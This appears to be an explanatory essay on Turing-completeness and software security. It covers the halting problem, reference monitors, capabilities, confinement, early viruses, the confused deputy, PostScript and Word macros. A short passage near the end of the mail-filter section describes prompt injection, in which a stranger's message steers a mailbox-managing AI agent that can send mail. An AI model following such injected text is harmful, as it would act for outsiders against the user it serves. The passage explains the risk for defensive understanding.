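# Turing-complete systems and software security, from shared computers to AI agents

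## What Turing-completeness is and why it matters for security

A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run. General-purpose programming languages such as Python and JavaScript have this property by design. Other systems gained it later. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) points out that the database query language SQL became Turing-complete when its designers added a clause for recursive queries.

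The important thing for security is who writes the program. Software that displays documents or sorts mail handles data from strangers. If the software can only store or match that data, the worst a stranger can supply is bad data. But if it treats the data as instructions in a Turing-complete language, a stranger can supply any program, and there is no general way to predict what it will do.

### Turing's machine

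Turing-completeness is named after the mathematician Alan Turing. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a simple machine modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Depending on its state and the scanned symbol, it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Its program is a finite table of these moves. One of Turing's first examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

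Turing argued that moves of this kind cover everything a human clerk could calculate by following rules. He acknowledged that such arguments rest on intuition, but he also outlined a proof that his definition was equivalent to a very different one by the logician Alonzo Church.

The same paper contains the idea behind every later interpreter (software that reads text or data and acts on it as instructions). Turing showed how to write any machine's table as a string of letters. He then built a universal machine, which takes such a string on its tape and prints whatever the described machine would print. The universal machine's own table never changes, because the program arrives as data. A system is Turing-complete when somebody can make it do what the universal machine does.

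Strictly speaking, no physical computer is Turing-complete, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and real memory is finite. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so a program running on it without outside input or random choices must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a checker could run the program until one of these happens. But a memory of only a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, a number with some 300,000 digits, so in practice the theory of machines with unlimited memory is the better guide.

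### The halting problem

Perhaps the simplest question about a program is whether it ever finishes, but no program can answer it correctly for every program and input. The proof takes a few lines. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives it in roughly this form.

Suppose a subroutine *H* takes any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether *p* halts on *x*. We could then write a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and uses *H* to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. If *H* reports that *p* halts, *q* loops forever; otherwise, *q* stops. If we run *q* on its own text and it halts, *H* must have reported that it doesn't, and if it runs forever, *H* must have reported that it halts. *H* is wrong in both cases, so no such *H* exists.

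The argument doesn't depend on how *H* works, so a more sophisticated *H* also fails on the *q* built from it. The argument does require a language in which someone can write *q*, including its endless loop. Turing-complete languages allow this, but a more restricted language may not, which suggests a way to avoid the problem.

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. They trace the familiar argument to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene and the phrase "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, but they think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit. Turing did prove that no machine can tell, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

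This older result is arguably the more useful of the two for a security checker. A defender wants to know whether a program will ever send a message or delete a file, which is the same kind of question as whether it will ever print a given symbol. Answering it is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts. Given any program, we can remove every instruction that prints some chosen symbol and add one that prints it just before the program stops. The modified program prints the symbol only if the original halts, so a method for predicting printing would also predict halting.

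### Rice's theorem and the limits of checkers

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond single questions in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns only what a program computes, then no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem therefore applies to whether a program will ever send anything, but not to whether its text contains the word "send", which a simple search can settle.

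Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker can always tell whether a program will leak the user's address book. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *a* and input *i*, we could write a program *t* that simulates *a* on *i* in isolation, so that the simulation leaks nothing, and then mails out the address book. Since *t* leaks the address book if and only if *a* halts on *i*, the checker could solve the halting problem by examining the text of *t* without running it.

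Any tool that checks the behaviour of programs in a Turing-complete language therefore has at least one of three faults: it misses some bad programs, rejects some good ones, or never gives an answer for some. Its designer can only choose which faults to accept. Running a program and watching it can reveal a leak, but can't rule out one that would happen after the watching stops.

The theorem concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out checking particular ones. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and software engineers have tools that prove certain real device-driver routines always finish. Programs written in good faith tend to be easier to check because their authors needed to understand them. Attackers don't need to keep their programs understandable, and an attacker who knows which checker is in use can write a program on which it fails. A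 checker's success rate on programs written in good faith is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle hostile ones.

### Four ways round the theorem

A designer who cannot predict what an arbitrary program will do still has four options: make the language less powerful, accept an imperfect checker, limit the resources the program uses, or control which actions it can take. Most later defences use one or more of these.

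Weakening the language means choosing one in which *q* cannot be written. Theorists rank languages by the machinery they require. A regular language needs only a fixed number of states and no other memory, which is enough to look for a word in a subject line. A context-free language adds a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, which lets structures nest to any depth. In these two classes, a "program" is a pattern or grammar that accepts or rejects its input. Programming languages proper rank above these two classes. In a total language, every program is guaranteed to finish, for instance because how many times each loop runs is fixed before the loop begins. A Turing-complete language does not have that guarantee.

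| Kind of language | Does every run finish? | Can a checker always tell whether any input leads to a given result? | Can a checker always tell whether two programs agree on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | Yes | Yes | Only for the deterministic kind, where the parser never has to guess |
| Total | Yes | No | No |
| Turing-complete | No, and no checker can always tell which runs do | No | No |

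In a total language, every program finishes, so one can find a program's result on a known input by running it, however long that takes. Questions about all possible inputs are still undecidable in general. For example, a program can take a number *n*, simulate a fixed Turing machine for *n* steps, and print 1 if the machine has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but determining whether any *n* makes it print 1 means determining whether the machine ever halts. Rice made a closely related point at the end of his paper, that his theorem still holds for functions that always give an answer, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which correspond to programs with bounded loops. A designer who wants a checker that can settle most questions about behaviour therefore has to choose one of the weaker languages in the top two rows of the table.

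Sassaman and colleagues base a design rule on the ranking, which is that each input format should be no more powerful than its purpose requires. They regard computational power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. The rule is central to the school of thought known as language-theoretic security.

An imperfect checker is usually designed to reject some good programs, since that error does the least damage to security. Proof-carrying code works this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* discusses it as an alternative to monitoring programs as they run. The supplier sends a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof mechanically before running the program. The check is routine, but finding a proof can be hard, and a harmless program is rejected if its author couldn't find one.

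Metering stops any program that is still running after a set number of steps. Whether an arbitrary program will ever finish is undecidable, but we can find out whether it finishes within a million steps by running it for that many. The limit also stops legitimate programs that need more steps, and it doesn't prevent harm that a program can do before reaching it.

Mediation allows a program to perform any computation, but requires every sensitive action to pass through a trusted component, called a reference monitor, that can block it. Nobody has to predict what the program will do.

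### What a monitor can enforce

It is not obvious how much a monitor can achieve if it sees only what a program has done so far. Schneider's paper, published in 2000, marks out the limits. He considered mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism has no information about future steps or about other ways the run might have gone. From this he derived three conditions on any policy it can enforce:

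1. The verdict on a run depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has become unacceptable, no continuation makes it acceptable again.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties in an older technical sense, meaning they require that some definite bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control, where permission depends on what the program did earlier, as a typical example.

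Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. Sending isn't permitted in the second state, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send. The program can be arbitrarily complicated, but the monitor is about as simple as a regular expression. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of enforcement, because the monitor doesn't have to determine what the program would have done next.

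But a monitor cannot enforce every policy. It can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because at every point delivery might still come later. It also cannot enforce exactly the policy that no secret influences what an outsider sees, because that requires comparing the run with other runs that did not happen. It can only enforce a stricter policy, which also blocks some harmless runs. There are also safety properties it cannot enforce. For example, it cannot guarantee that a user waits at most ten seconds for a resource, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. It can enforce the policy if the wait is measured in execution steps instead of seconds, which is one reason metering and mediation work well together.

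There are also engineering conditions: the monitor has to see every relevant step, the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and someone has to list every way of sending a message, including, as Schneider warns, those buried deep inside the system. This last condition may be the hardest to meet in practice, and the theorem doesn't help with channels that nobody thought of.

### One mail filter in three versions

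Consider a filter that sorts incoming mail by a list of rules.

The matching filter can only compare each message with fixed patterns and move it to a folder, and it always finishes. Because its patterns are regular, a program can check whether two rules overlap or whether any message could trigger a given rule.

The rewriting filter applies rules that replace one piece of text in the message with another, starting again from the top after each replacement until no rule applies. This small change makes it Turing-complete. The message serves as the tape, a marker in the text records the machine's position and state, and each rule carries out one or more lines of Turing's table. Some combinations of rules and message will run for ever, and no checker can identify all of them. But the filter can still only alter and file a message. If the operator stops it after ten thousand replacements, caps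 the size of the text, and delivers the original message when it hits either limit, the remaining damage is limited to some wasted computing and perhaps a garbled or misfiled message, which can matter if the message was a warning.

The forwarding filter has no loops. It goes through its rules once, in order, so forty rules take at most forty steps. But it is allowed to send mail, and one rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address is enough to leak a company's accounts. That rule finishes in milliseconds, long before any meter would stop it. The weak language helps a little, because a checker can go through every path and list the addresses the rules name, but somebody still has to decide which are acceptable. And if a rule takes its destination from the incoming message, whoever writes the message chooses where the mail goes. The filter is then a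 confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

The forwarding filter needs a monitor. Schneider's rule against sending after reading would stop the filter from ever sending anything, since it reads every message. A monitor can enforce a rule that mail may go only to addresses on the owner's list, because that rule is a safety property. Information can still leak through differences between runs, even when every run obeys the rule. For example, if the filter sends an acknowledgement to a listed address only when a message contains a certain word, the recipient learns whether the word was there.

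A language's power and a program's authority, meaning what it can affect in the world, are therefore separate risks. Removing loops does not prevent forwarding, and a program that is banned from sending can still get stuck in endless rewriting. The remedy for excess authority is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the authority its task needs. One way to apply this rule is to give programs capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and permit its use.

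A filter that could both rewrite without limit and send mail would carry both risks, and similar software now exists. A language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with memory and tools, to carry out a task. A tool call is structured output from the model that ordinary software executes as an action, such as sending a message. An agent that manages a mailbox combines the rewriting filter's loop with the forwarding filter's ability to send mail. It also has no fixed list of rules to inspect, because the messages it reads can steer it. A stranger may write a message that the model follows as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

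## Limits on untrusted programs in shared computers, 1966–1988

Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, switched one computer rapidly among many users' programs. Users shared its memory and disks, so a faulty or hostile program could read or change another user's data or stop the whole machine. The person who wrote it might be a customer with a valid account. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and that in every one a user could write a program that obtained information it had no permission to read.

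Designers limited what a program could access. A weaker programming language would have been no use to these customers, who needed to run their own programs, and limits on access were also far easier to check. In a simple scheme, the hardware stores the start and length of the running program's area of memory. If the area starts at location 20,000 and is 10,000 locations long, the hardware refuses any reference outside 20,000 to 29,999, whether the program is adding up a payroll or simulating a Turing machine. Only the supervisor, the trusted program that shares out the machine, can change the two stored numbers.

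### Access lists and capabilities

Users wanted to share files and borrow each other's programs, which ruled out the simple solution of isolating them completely. The supervisor therefore needed a record of who could use what. Suppose Alice may read and write a payroll file and Bob may only read it. An access control list stores these permissions with the file. When Bob's program asks for the file by name, the supervisor looks for Bob on the list.

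Capability systems store the permissions with the program instead. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965), an MIT report that a journal published in 1966, introduced the idea. The supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory or an input/output function, and states which actions are allowed. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. It can't forge a capability, because a number with no matching entry refers to nothing. If a program tries to use a missing entry, or to write where it may only read, the supervisor suspends it and alerts the program that started it.

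A program could also start another program with a shorter list of capabilities, passing on some of its own but none that it lacked. Dennis and Van Horn mainly intended this for debugging, so that a programmer could test a faulty routine without giving it access to any permanent files, but the same arrangement works for a hostile routine.

| | Access list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the permission sit? | With the file | With the running program |
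| How does a program refer to the file? | By a name anyone can type | By the capability itself |
| Who usually holds permissions? | A user account | One running program |
| How does a program pass permission on? | Someone edits the file's list | The program sends a copy of the capability |

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two systems differ in how permissions change and who holds them. Many people had concluded that the systems were equivalent because both kinds of record can describe the same permissions at any one moment. Access lists usually name people, so every program Bob runs, even a game he tries once, can do everything Bob can do, including delete his thesis. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, which a program uses without having to select it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally proved, in *On access control, capabilities,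 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two approaches differ fundamentally.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, which they described as warnings rather than absolute rules. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had published a year earlier in an article about the Multics time-sharing system. Five of the eight principles matter most when users can supply arbitrary programs.

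Saltzer and Schroeder applied least privilege to users as well as programs. The principle limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. It also means that if someone misuses a permission, investigators need to examine only the few programs that had it.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the owner may have withdrawn permission since.

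Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough to inspect. Ordinary use rarely exercises the paths an attacker would look for, so inspectors have to find them by reading the code.

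Least common mechanism means that users should share as little of the system as possible, since anything two users share may carry information from one to the other. Butler Lampson had already shown how hard it was to find all the ways this could happen.

### The confinement problem

Access rules control who can read a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service. The service might calculate taxes, for example, and need to read the customer's private figures. Wrong results would at least leave the customer with evidence, but the customer would probably never find out if the service secretly passed the figures to its owner.

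Lampson wanted to confine any program whatever, so that it could send information to nobody except its caller. A confined program might stop working, but it must not leak. He listed the routes he could think of and suggested ways to block them:

| Route | How the data gets out | Lampson's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between calls | The service keeps the data until its owner next runs it | A confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next |
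| Files and messages | The service writes or sends the data where its owner can read it | The supervisor blocks storage that an unconfined program could read |
| File locks | The service opens and closes files, and an accomplice tests which are in use | The supervisor gives the service a private copy if someone else wants to write |
| The bill | The service encodes data in the amount it charges | The customer works out the bill from published terms, and the service may refuse the job |
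| System load | The service makes the machine faster or slower, and an accomplice times it | The supervisor makes the load follow a pattern the customer has set |

Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, would work but is impractical because even ordinary requests to the supervisor count as calls. Lampson relaxed the rule to let a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The supervisor has to be trusted, so its programmers must find and block every leak through it.

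Lampson used the term covert channels for routes not intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. His rules are hard to enforce against them for three reasons. There is no rigorous way to list all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. A program can send a message through even a faint or noisy channel by using an error-correcting code, though more slowly. Blocking the channels also reduces performance, since the supervisor may have to slow the program down or make unnecessary disk requests to disguise its activity.

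The easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a megabyte would take about three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes.

### Cohen's viruses

Confinement concerns programs that users distrust. In 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student, showed that a virus could spread through programs that users trusted. A virus, as he defined it, infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself into them, and the copy may differ from the original. When Alice runs an infected program, the virus runs with her authority and can infect any program she is allowed to modify. If Bob then runs one of those programs, the virus can spread with his authority too, all without any access check failing.

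*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes tests of a virus on a shared Unix computer. Cohen had the idea on 3 November 1983 and had a working virus after eight hours of expert work. With the administrators' permission, he put it in a new program that drew diagrams of file directories, then announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, he gained all system rights within an hour, and the average was under 30 minutes. The fastest trial took under five minutes. The virus infected even users who knew about the experiment. Cohen triggered the infections by hand and did no damage, but the administrators then banned further security experiments.

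In July 1984, Cohen got a second chance to test a virus, on a Univac 1108 computer with a stricter security policy, the Bell–LaPadula model. This policy gives each user and file a secrecy level. Users can't read files above their own level or write to files below it, which stops secrets from flowing downwards. But a user with a high clearance can still run a program written at a low level, so a virus can spread upwards without exploiting a bug. Cohen's virus made its first infection after 18 hours of computer time, and after 26 hours he demonstrated it moving from a lower level to a higher one.

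The experiments show that an attacker needed little effort and no flaw in the system. One version, in the Unix command language, was seven lines long and took fifteen minutes to write. Five trials on one machine aren't enough to predict how fast a virus would spread elsewhere. Cohen used records of how people shared programs to estimate takeover times between 30 seconds and 48 hours.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, identified three conditions that together let a virus spread without limit: users share information, recipients can pass it on, and their software can treat it as a program in a general-purpose language. Removing any one of these limits the spread. For example, a mail system that can only display messages can't become infected, but it is of little use to programmers. Cohen thought most organisations would refuse to give up either sharing or general-purpose computing. He thought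 it more practical to limit how far information could travel, but warned that cautious limits would block more and more legitimate sharing.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves that no checker can always determine correctly whether a program is a virus before it runs. The proof uses the same technique as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a checker *D* is always correct. Someone can write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* itself and infects other programs only if *D* outputs "not a virus". *D* is then wrong about *P* in both cases, because *P* infects nothing if *D* classifies it as a virus and spreads if *D* doesn't.

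Watching a program's behaviour is not enough to identify a virus, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus.

Detectors can still be useful. Cohen points out that a scanner can recognise any particular virus, for instance by a string of digits at its start. The attacker can then change one digit, and the defender has to update the scanner. A defender can also look for suspicious patterns and accept some false alarms and misses.

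The proof doesn't affect another defence, least privilege. The infected program in the Unix trials drew diagrams, and it didn't need to modify other programs to do that. Under least privilege, it would not have had the authority to modify them, and nobody would have had to decide whether it was a virus. Compilers and installers are harder to restrict in this way because their job is to write programs.

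### The confused deputy

A program may need an authority for one purpose and end up using it for another. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a time-sharing company, about eleven years earlier. The compiler was kept in a directory called SYSX and could write optional debugging output to any file the user named.

1. Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its staff changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
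2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned this name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
6. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler wrote over the billing records.

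The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became dangerous only when somebody else added the licence.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might legitimately have access to that directory. It could refuse the name BILL, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler choose whether to use its own authority or the user's. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

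An access list on each file doesn't solve the problem. Leaving the compiler off BILL's list protects the billing records, but STAT's list has to include the compiler so that it can record statistics. A user can then name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics, because the list lets the compiler write to STAT whether the write is for its own purposes or for a user.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the output. A user who has no capability for BILL or STAT can't direct the output to either file. The compiler never has to look up a file name or judge whether a request is proper, because the capability both identifies the file and authorizes writing to it.

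The programmer still has to make sure the program uses each capability only for its intended purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can become a confused deputy again.

### Objections to capabilities

Capabilities seem harder to take back than permissions on an access list. With an access list, Alice can withdraw Bob's access to a file by deleting his name. If she has given him a capability, only he can remove it from his own list, and he may have passed copies to others. The usual solution is a method David Redell described in 1974. Alice gives Bob a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes his requests to the file and which she can turn off. When she does, Bob's capability and every copy of it stop working. She has to set this up before she shares the file, and each request takes an extra step, although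 later capability systems reduced that overhead.

An access list also makes it easier to see who has direct permission to open a file. An administrator can read the file's list, whereas capabilities for the file may be scattered among hundreds of running programs. But Saltzer and Schroeder note that someone missing from the list may be able to edit it, or to change who can edit it. Tymshare's user could damage BILL without having permission to write to it. In a capability system, a program can send a capability only to a program it can already reach, so an auditor can follow the connections between programs to find the furthest any permission could spread. This gives a fuller picture than an access list, but administrators can still reasonably complain that they have no quick list of names.

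In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that a pure capability system couldn't enforce secrecy levels. A low-level program could store its capability for writing to a low-level file in memory that a high-level program could read. The high-level program could then use that capability to write secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems in which a capability is a string of bits that programs can copy like other data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data from a lower level doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it.

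Compatibility with existing software may be the most serious obstacle. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both, and he argued that capabilities had to be the foundation. That advice is expensive to follow for anyone with a large collection of existing software. Hardy also had a commercial interest in the argument, because his company, Key Logic, had built such a system, KeyKOS.

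A system can adopt capabilities in part. Unix has file descriptors, numbers that a program uses to refer to files it already has open, and Miller and colleagues regard them as close to capabilities. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, uses them to repair Hardy's compiler. A separate launcher with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the user isn't allowed to write to the file, the launcher can't open it. The old problem remains if the compiler still opens any other file by a name the user supplies.

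## Documents that run programs, 1984–2023

The viruses Cohen described need software that treats shared information as a program. People often share documents, but most early ones contained nothing that software could run. From the 1980s, software makers added general-purpose programming languages to printed pages, forms, letters and spreadsheets. This let authors automate tasks, but it also meant that opening a stranger's file could run the stranger's program.

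### PostScript and PDF

Adobe completed PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, in 1984 and, according to its *PostScript Language Reference Manual* (1992), released it in 1985. A PostScript file is a program that the printer runs to produce a page. The language has variables, procedures, conditions and loops, so an author can draw a hundred evenly spaced lines with one short loop.

The drawback is that no checker can always predict the result, as with any Turing-complete language. To show page 50, software may have to run the code for the first 49 pages, because any of them could change a variable that page 50 uses.

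PostScript can also manage files. HP's *PostScript Emulation Manual* lists operators that open and delete files, and one that runs a procedure for every file whose name matches a pattern. These are useful on a printer that stores fonts on its own disk. On an office computer, a document could use the same operators to open or delete the files of someone who only wanted to view it.

PDF, which Adobe introduced in 1993, kept PostScript's outlines, fills, text and images placed by coordinates, but it describes each page with a plain list of drawing commands, without variables, procedures or loops. To turn PostScript into PDF, a converter runs the program once and records what it draws, so a loop that draws a hundred lines becomes a hundred commands. The list may be longer than the program, but it always ends, and a reader can jump straight to page 50. Adobe wanted pages to display quickly and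 predictably, and the gain in security seems to have been largely a by-product.

General computation returned at the end of the 1990s, when Adobe added JavaScript to PDF so that forms could check a date or add up an order. Adobe didn't give these scripts free access to the user's files, but attackers used them to help exploit memory errors in the software that displayed the document. Because the scripts are separate from the drawing commands, a user can turn them off and still read most documents. PDF/A, a 2005 standard for archives, forbids them. Banning scripts doesn't prevent all unintended computation, since attackers later built a computer from the steps that decompress an image inside a PDF.

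### Ghostscript's safe mode

Many print servers and websites still process PostScript with Ghostscript, a free interpreter. Ghostscript had long offered a safe mode, called SAFER, that limited which files a document could access, but users had to turn it on. In April 2019 the developers announced that they would make SAFER the default within twelve months, according to release notes reproduced in Dubbs's *ghostscript-9.27*. They did so in version 9.50 later that year.

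Ghostscript's developers also rebuilt its safe mode. The old version depended on PostScript's own storage and on features of the interpreter, so a document's code ran alongside the controls meant to restrain it. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-14813* describes a flaw that let a specially written file turn the protection off and then reach the file system or run commands. The document could tamper with its own monitor, which Schneider's conditions forbid. *Security Hardening Ghostscript* explains how Artifex, the company behind the software, moved the checks into the core program that deals with the operating system, and moved the list of permitted files into memory that PostScript code can't reach. Ghostscript's documentation notes that the new mode leaves standard PostScript unchanged apart from the limits on files, so a document can still compute anything but has less access to the system.

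The new default broke some existing tools. In *default option introduced with ghostscript 9.50 leads toerror message*, Kakuto (2019) responded to a report about a typesetting program by adding an option to its settings that avoided the new restrictions. Documents could still escape the new mode. CVE Find's *Artifex Ghostscript 9.50* lists a 2024 flaw in which memory corruption let a file bypass safe mode, and another in which the text-recognition feature let a document read arbitrary files.

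### Word macros and the first document viruses

A macro was originally a recorded series of keystrokes and menu choices that a user could replay. Macro languages also let authors write conditions, create and alter files, change menus, and import and export data, according to UMBC's *Macro Viruses*. By the mid-1990s, Microsoft Word had a general-purpose macro language, a Word file could carry macros with it, and some macros ran as soon as the user opened the file. Macros ran with ambient authority, so they could do almost anything the user could do.

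Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) traces the first document macro virus to Joel McNamara, a researcher who wrote it in 1994 as a demonstration and kept it secret. In 1995, an unknown author released Concept, a virus that copied itself into Normal.dot, the template Word uses by default for every document, and from there into other documents. Concept did no deliberate damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft had unknowingly spread it on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers.

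At that time, fewer than 0.5% of Word users who called Microsoft for help reported problems with Concept. By late 1997, it accounted for half of all virus infections, according to Check Point Research. CIAC, a US Energy Department security team, had given a plausible reason for this success in its February 1996 bulletin, *CRITICAL Information Concerning Winword Macro Viruses*. Documents move between computers much more than programs do, because several people write and edit them. CIAC knew of six macro viruses when it published the bulletin, and by 1998 it had counted more than 1,000 variants.

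Stanford University (2000) reproduces an annual survey that found a very large increase in monthly infections per thousand PCs between early 1998 and early 1999, although the survey wasn't limited to macro viruses.

The Melissa virus, which appeared a few weeks later, spread much faster because it used email. CERT/CC (1999), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, received its first reports on the afternoon of Friday 26 March. When a user opened an infected document with macros enabled, Melissa lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then sent an infected document through Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read. The messages came from someone the recipient knew, and the subject line included that person's name. Melissa also infected Normal.dot, so it could later attach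 itself to the user's own documents and mail out confidential ones.

By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to a follow-up page from CERT/CC (1999), which had first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. The cost is much less certain. HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats* puts it at $80 million, while Check Point Research repeats a figure of $1.1 billion.

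Melissa exploited no new software flaw that CERT/CC knew of. Word ran the macro as designed, and Outlook sent mail because a program running with the user's authority instructed it to. On Apple's Macintosh computers, Melissa had much the same ability to compute but less authority. It could infect documents there but not send mail, so it spread more slowly.

### Warnings and signatures

Microsoft's early tool against macro viruses, ScanProt, scanned only for Concept, as Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses* acknowledges. From version 7.0a, Word could warn about any document that contained macros, except for files in the user's template folders, which it treated as safe. Viruses such as Concept copied themselves into those files. In 1999, Microsoft also fixed a flaw in which Word 97 gave no warning if the macros were in a template attached to the document.

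Word 2000 offered three security settings for macros. "Low" ran every macro, and "Medium" asked the user first. "High" ignored macros without asking unless they carried a digital signature from a source the user had chosen to trust. A signature can show who published a macro and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the macro does. Once a user trusts a publisher, Office will run every macro validly signed with the same certificate, including those in other files.

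Macro attacks declined after 2000. Check Point Research attributes the decline to the rise of criminals who wanted to record keystrokes or intercept web traffic, which macros did poorly. In 2010, Microsoft added Protected View, which opens files from the internet as read-only until the user clicks a button.

Macro attacks revived in the following years without needing a better macro language, because criminals realised that a macro only had to download and start a more capable program. To get past the warnings, they sent documents that looked like invoices or court summonses, with a picture telling the reader to click the button, and tens of thousands of people clicked it. Check Point Research built a system to detect these pictures and found hundreds of thousands of malicious documents. Attackers then altered the pictures slightly so that people could still read them but text-recognition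 software couldn't.

Such a warning leaves readers to judge a program without showing them what it will do. Readers who often receive legitimate macros also learn to click through the warning. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reports findings from two security companies. Expel found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware in early 2022 began with a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file, and Netskope found that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

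### Blocking macros from the internet

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. VBA, or Visual Basic for Applications, is the main macro language in Office. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) notes that Microsoft had disabled an older kind, Excel 4.0 macros, a month earlier.

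The new rule depends on where a file came from. Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to files from untrusted places, including browser downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out the checks that follow when a user opens a labelled file:

1. If the file is in a folder the user or administrator has designated as trusted, its macros run.
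2. If a trusted publisher has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has its own policy on such macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the file's macros before the change, they still run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros and shows a warning without a button to enable them.

A user can still remove the label in the file's properties, but a single click is no longer enough to run the macros. Blocking macros by label is a simple form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and checks the labels before the data is used. Office only has to read the label, so it doesn't need to predict what a macro will do. The method fails if the label is missing, as it is on files that arrive through the synchronisation program for OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service.

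Sophos' *Office macro security* criticizes Microsoft for taking closer to 25 years than 20 to adopt this default. Technology explains only part of the delay, since Windows had labelled downloads since 2004 and Office had let administrators block macros in labelled files since 2016. Large companies could therefore protect themselves well before 2022, while households and small firms without an administrator mostly relied on the warnings.

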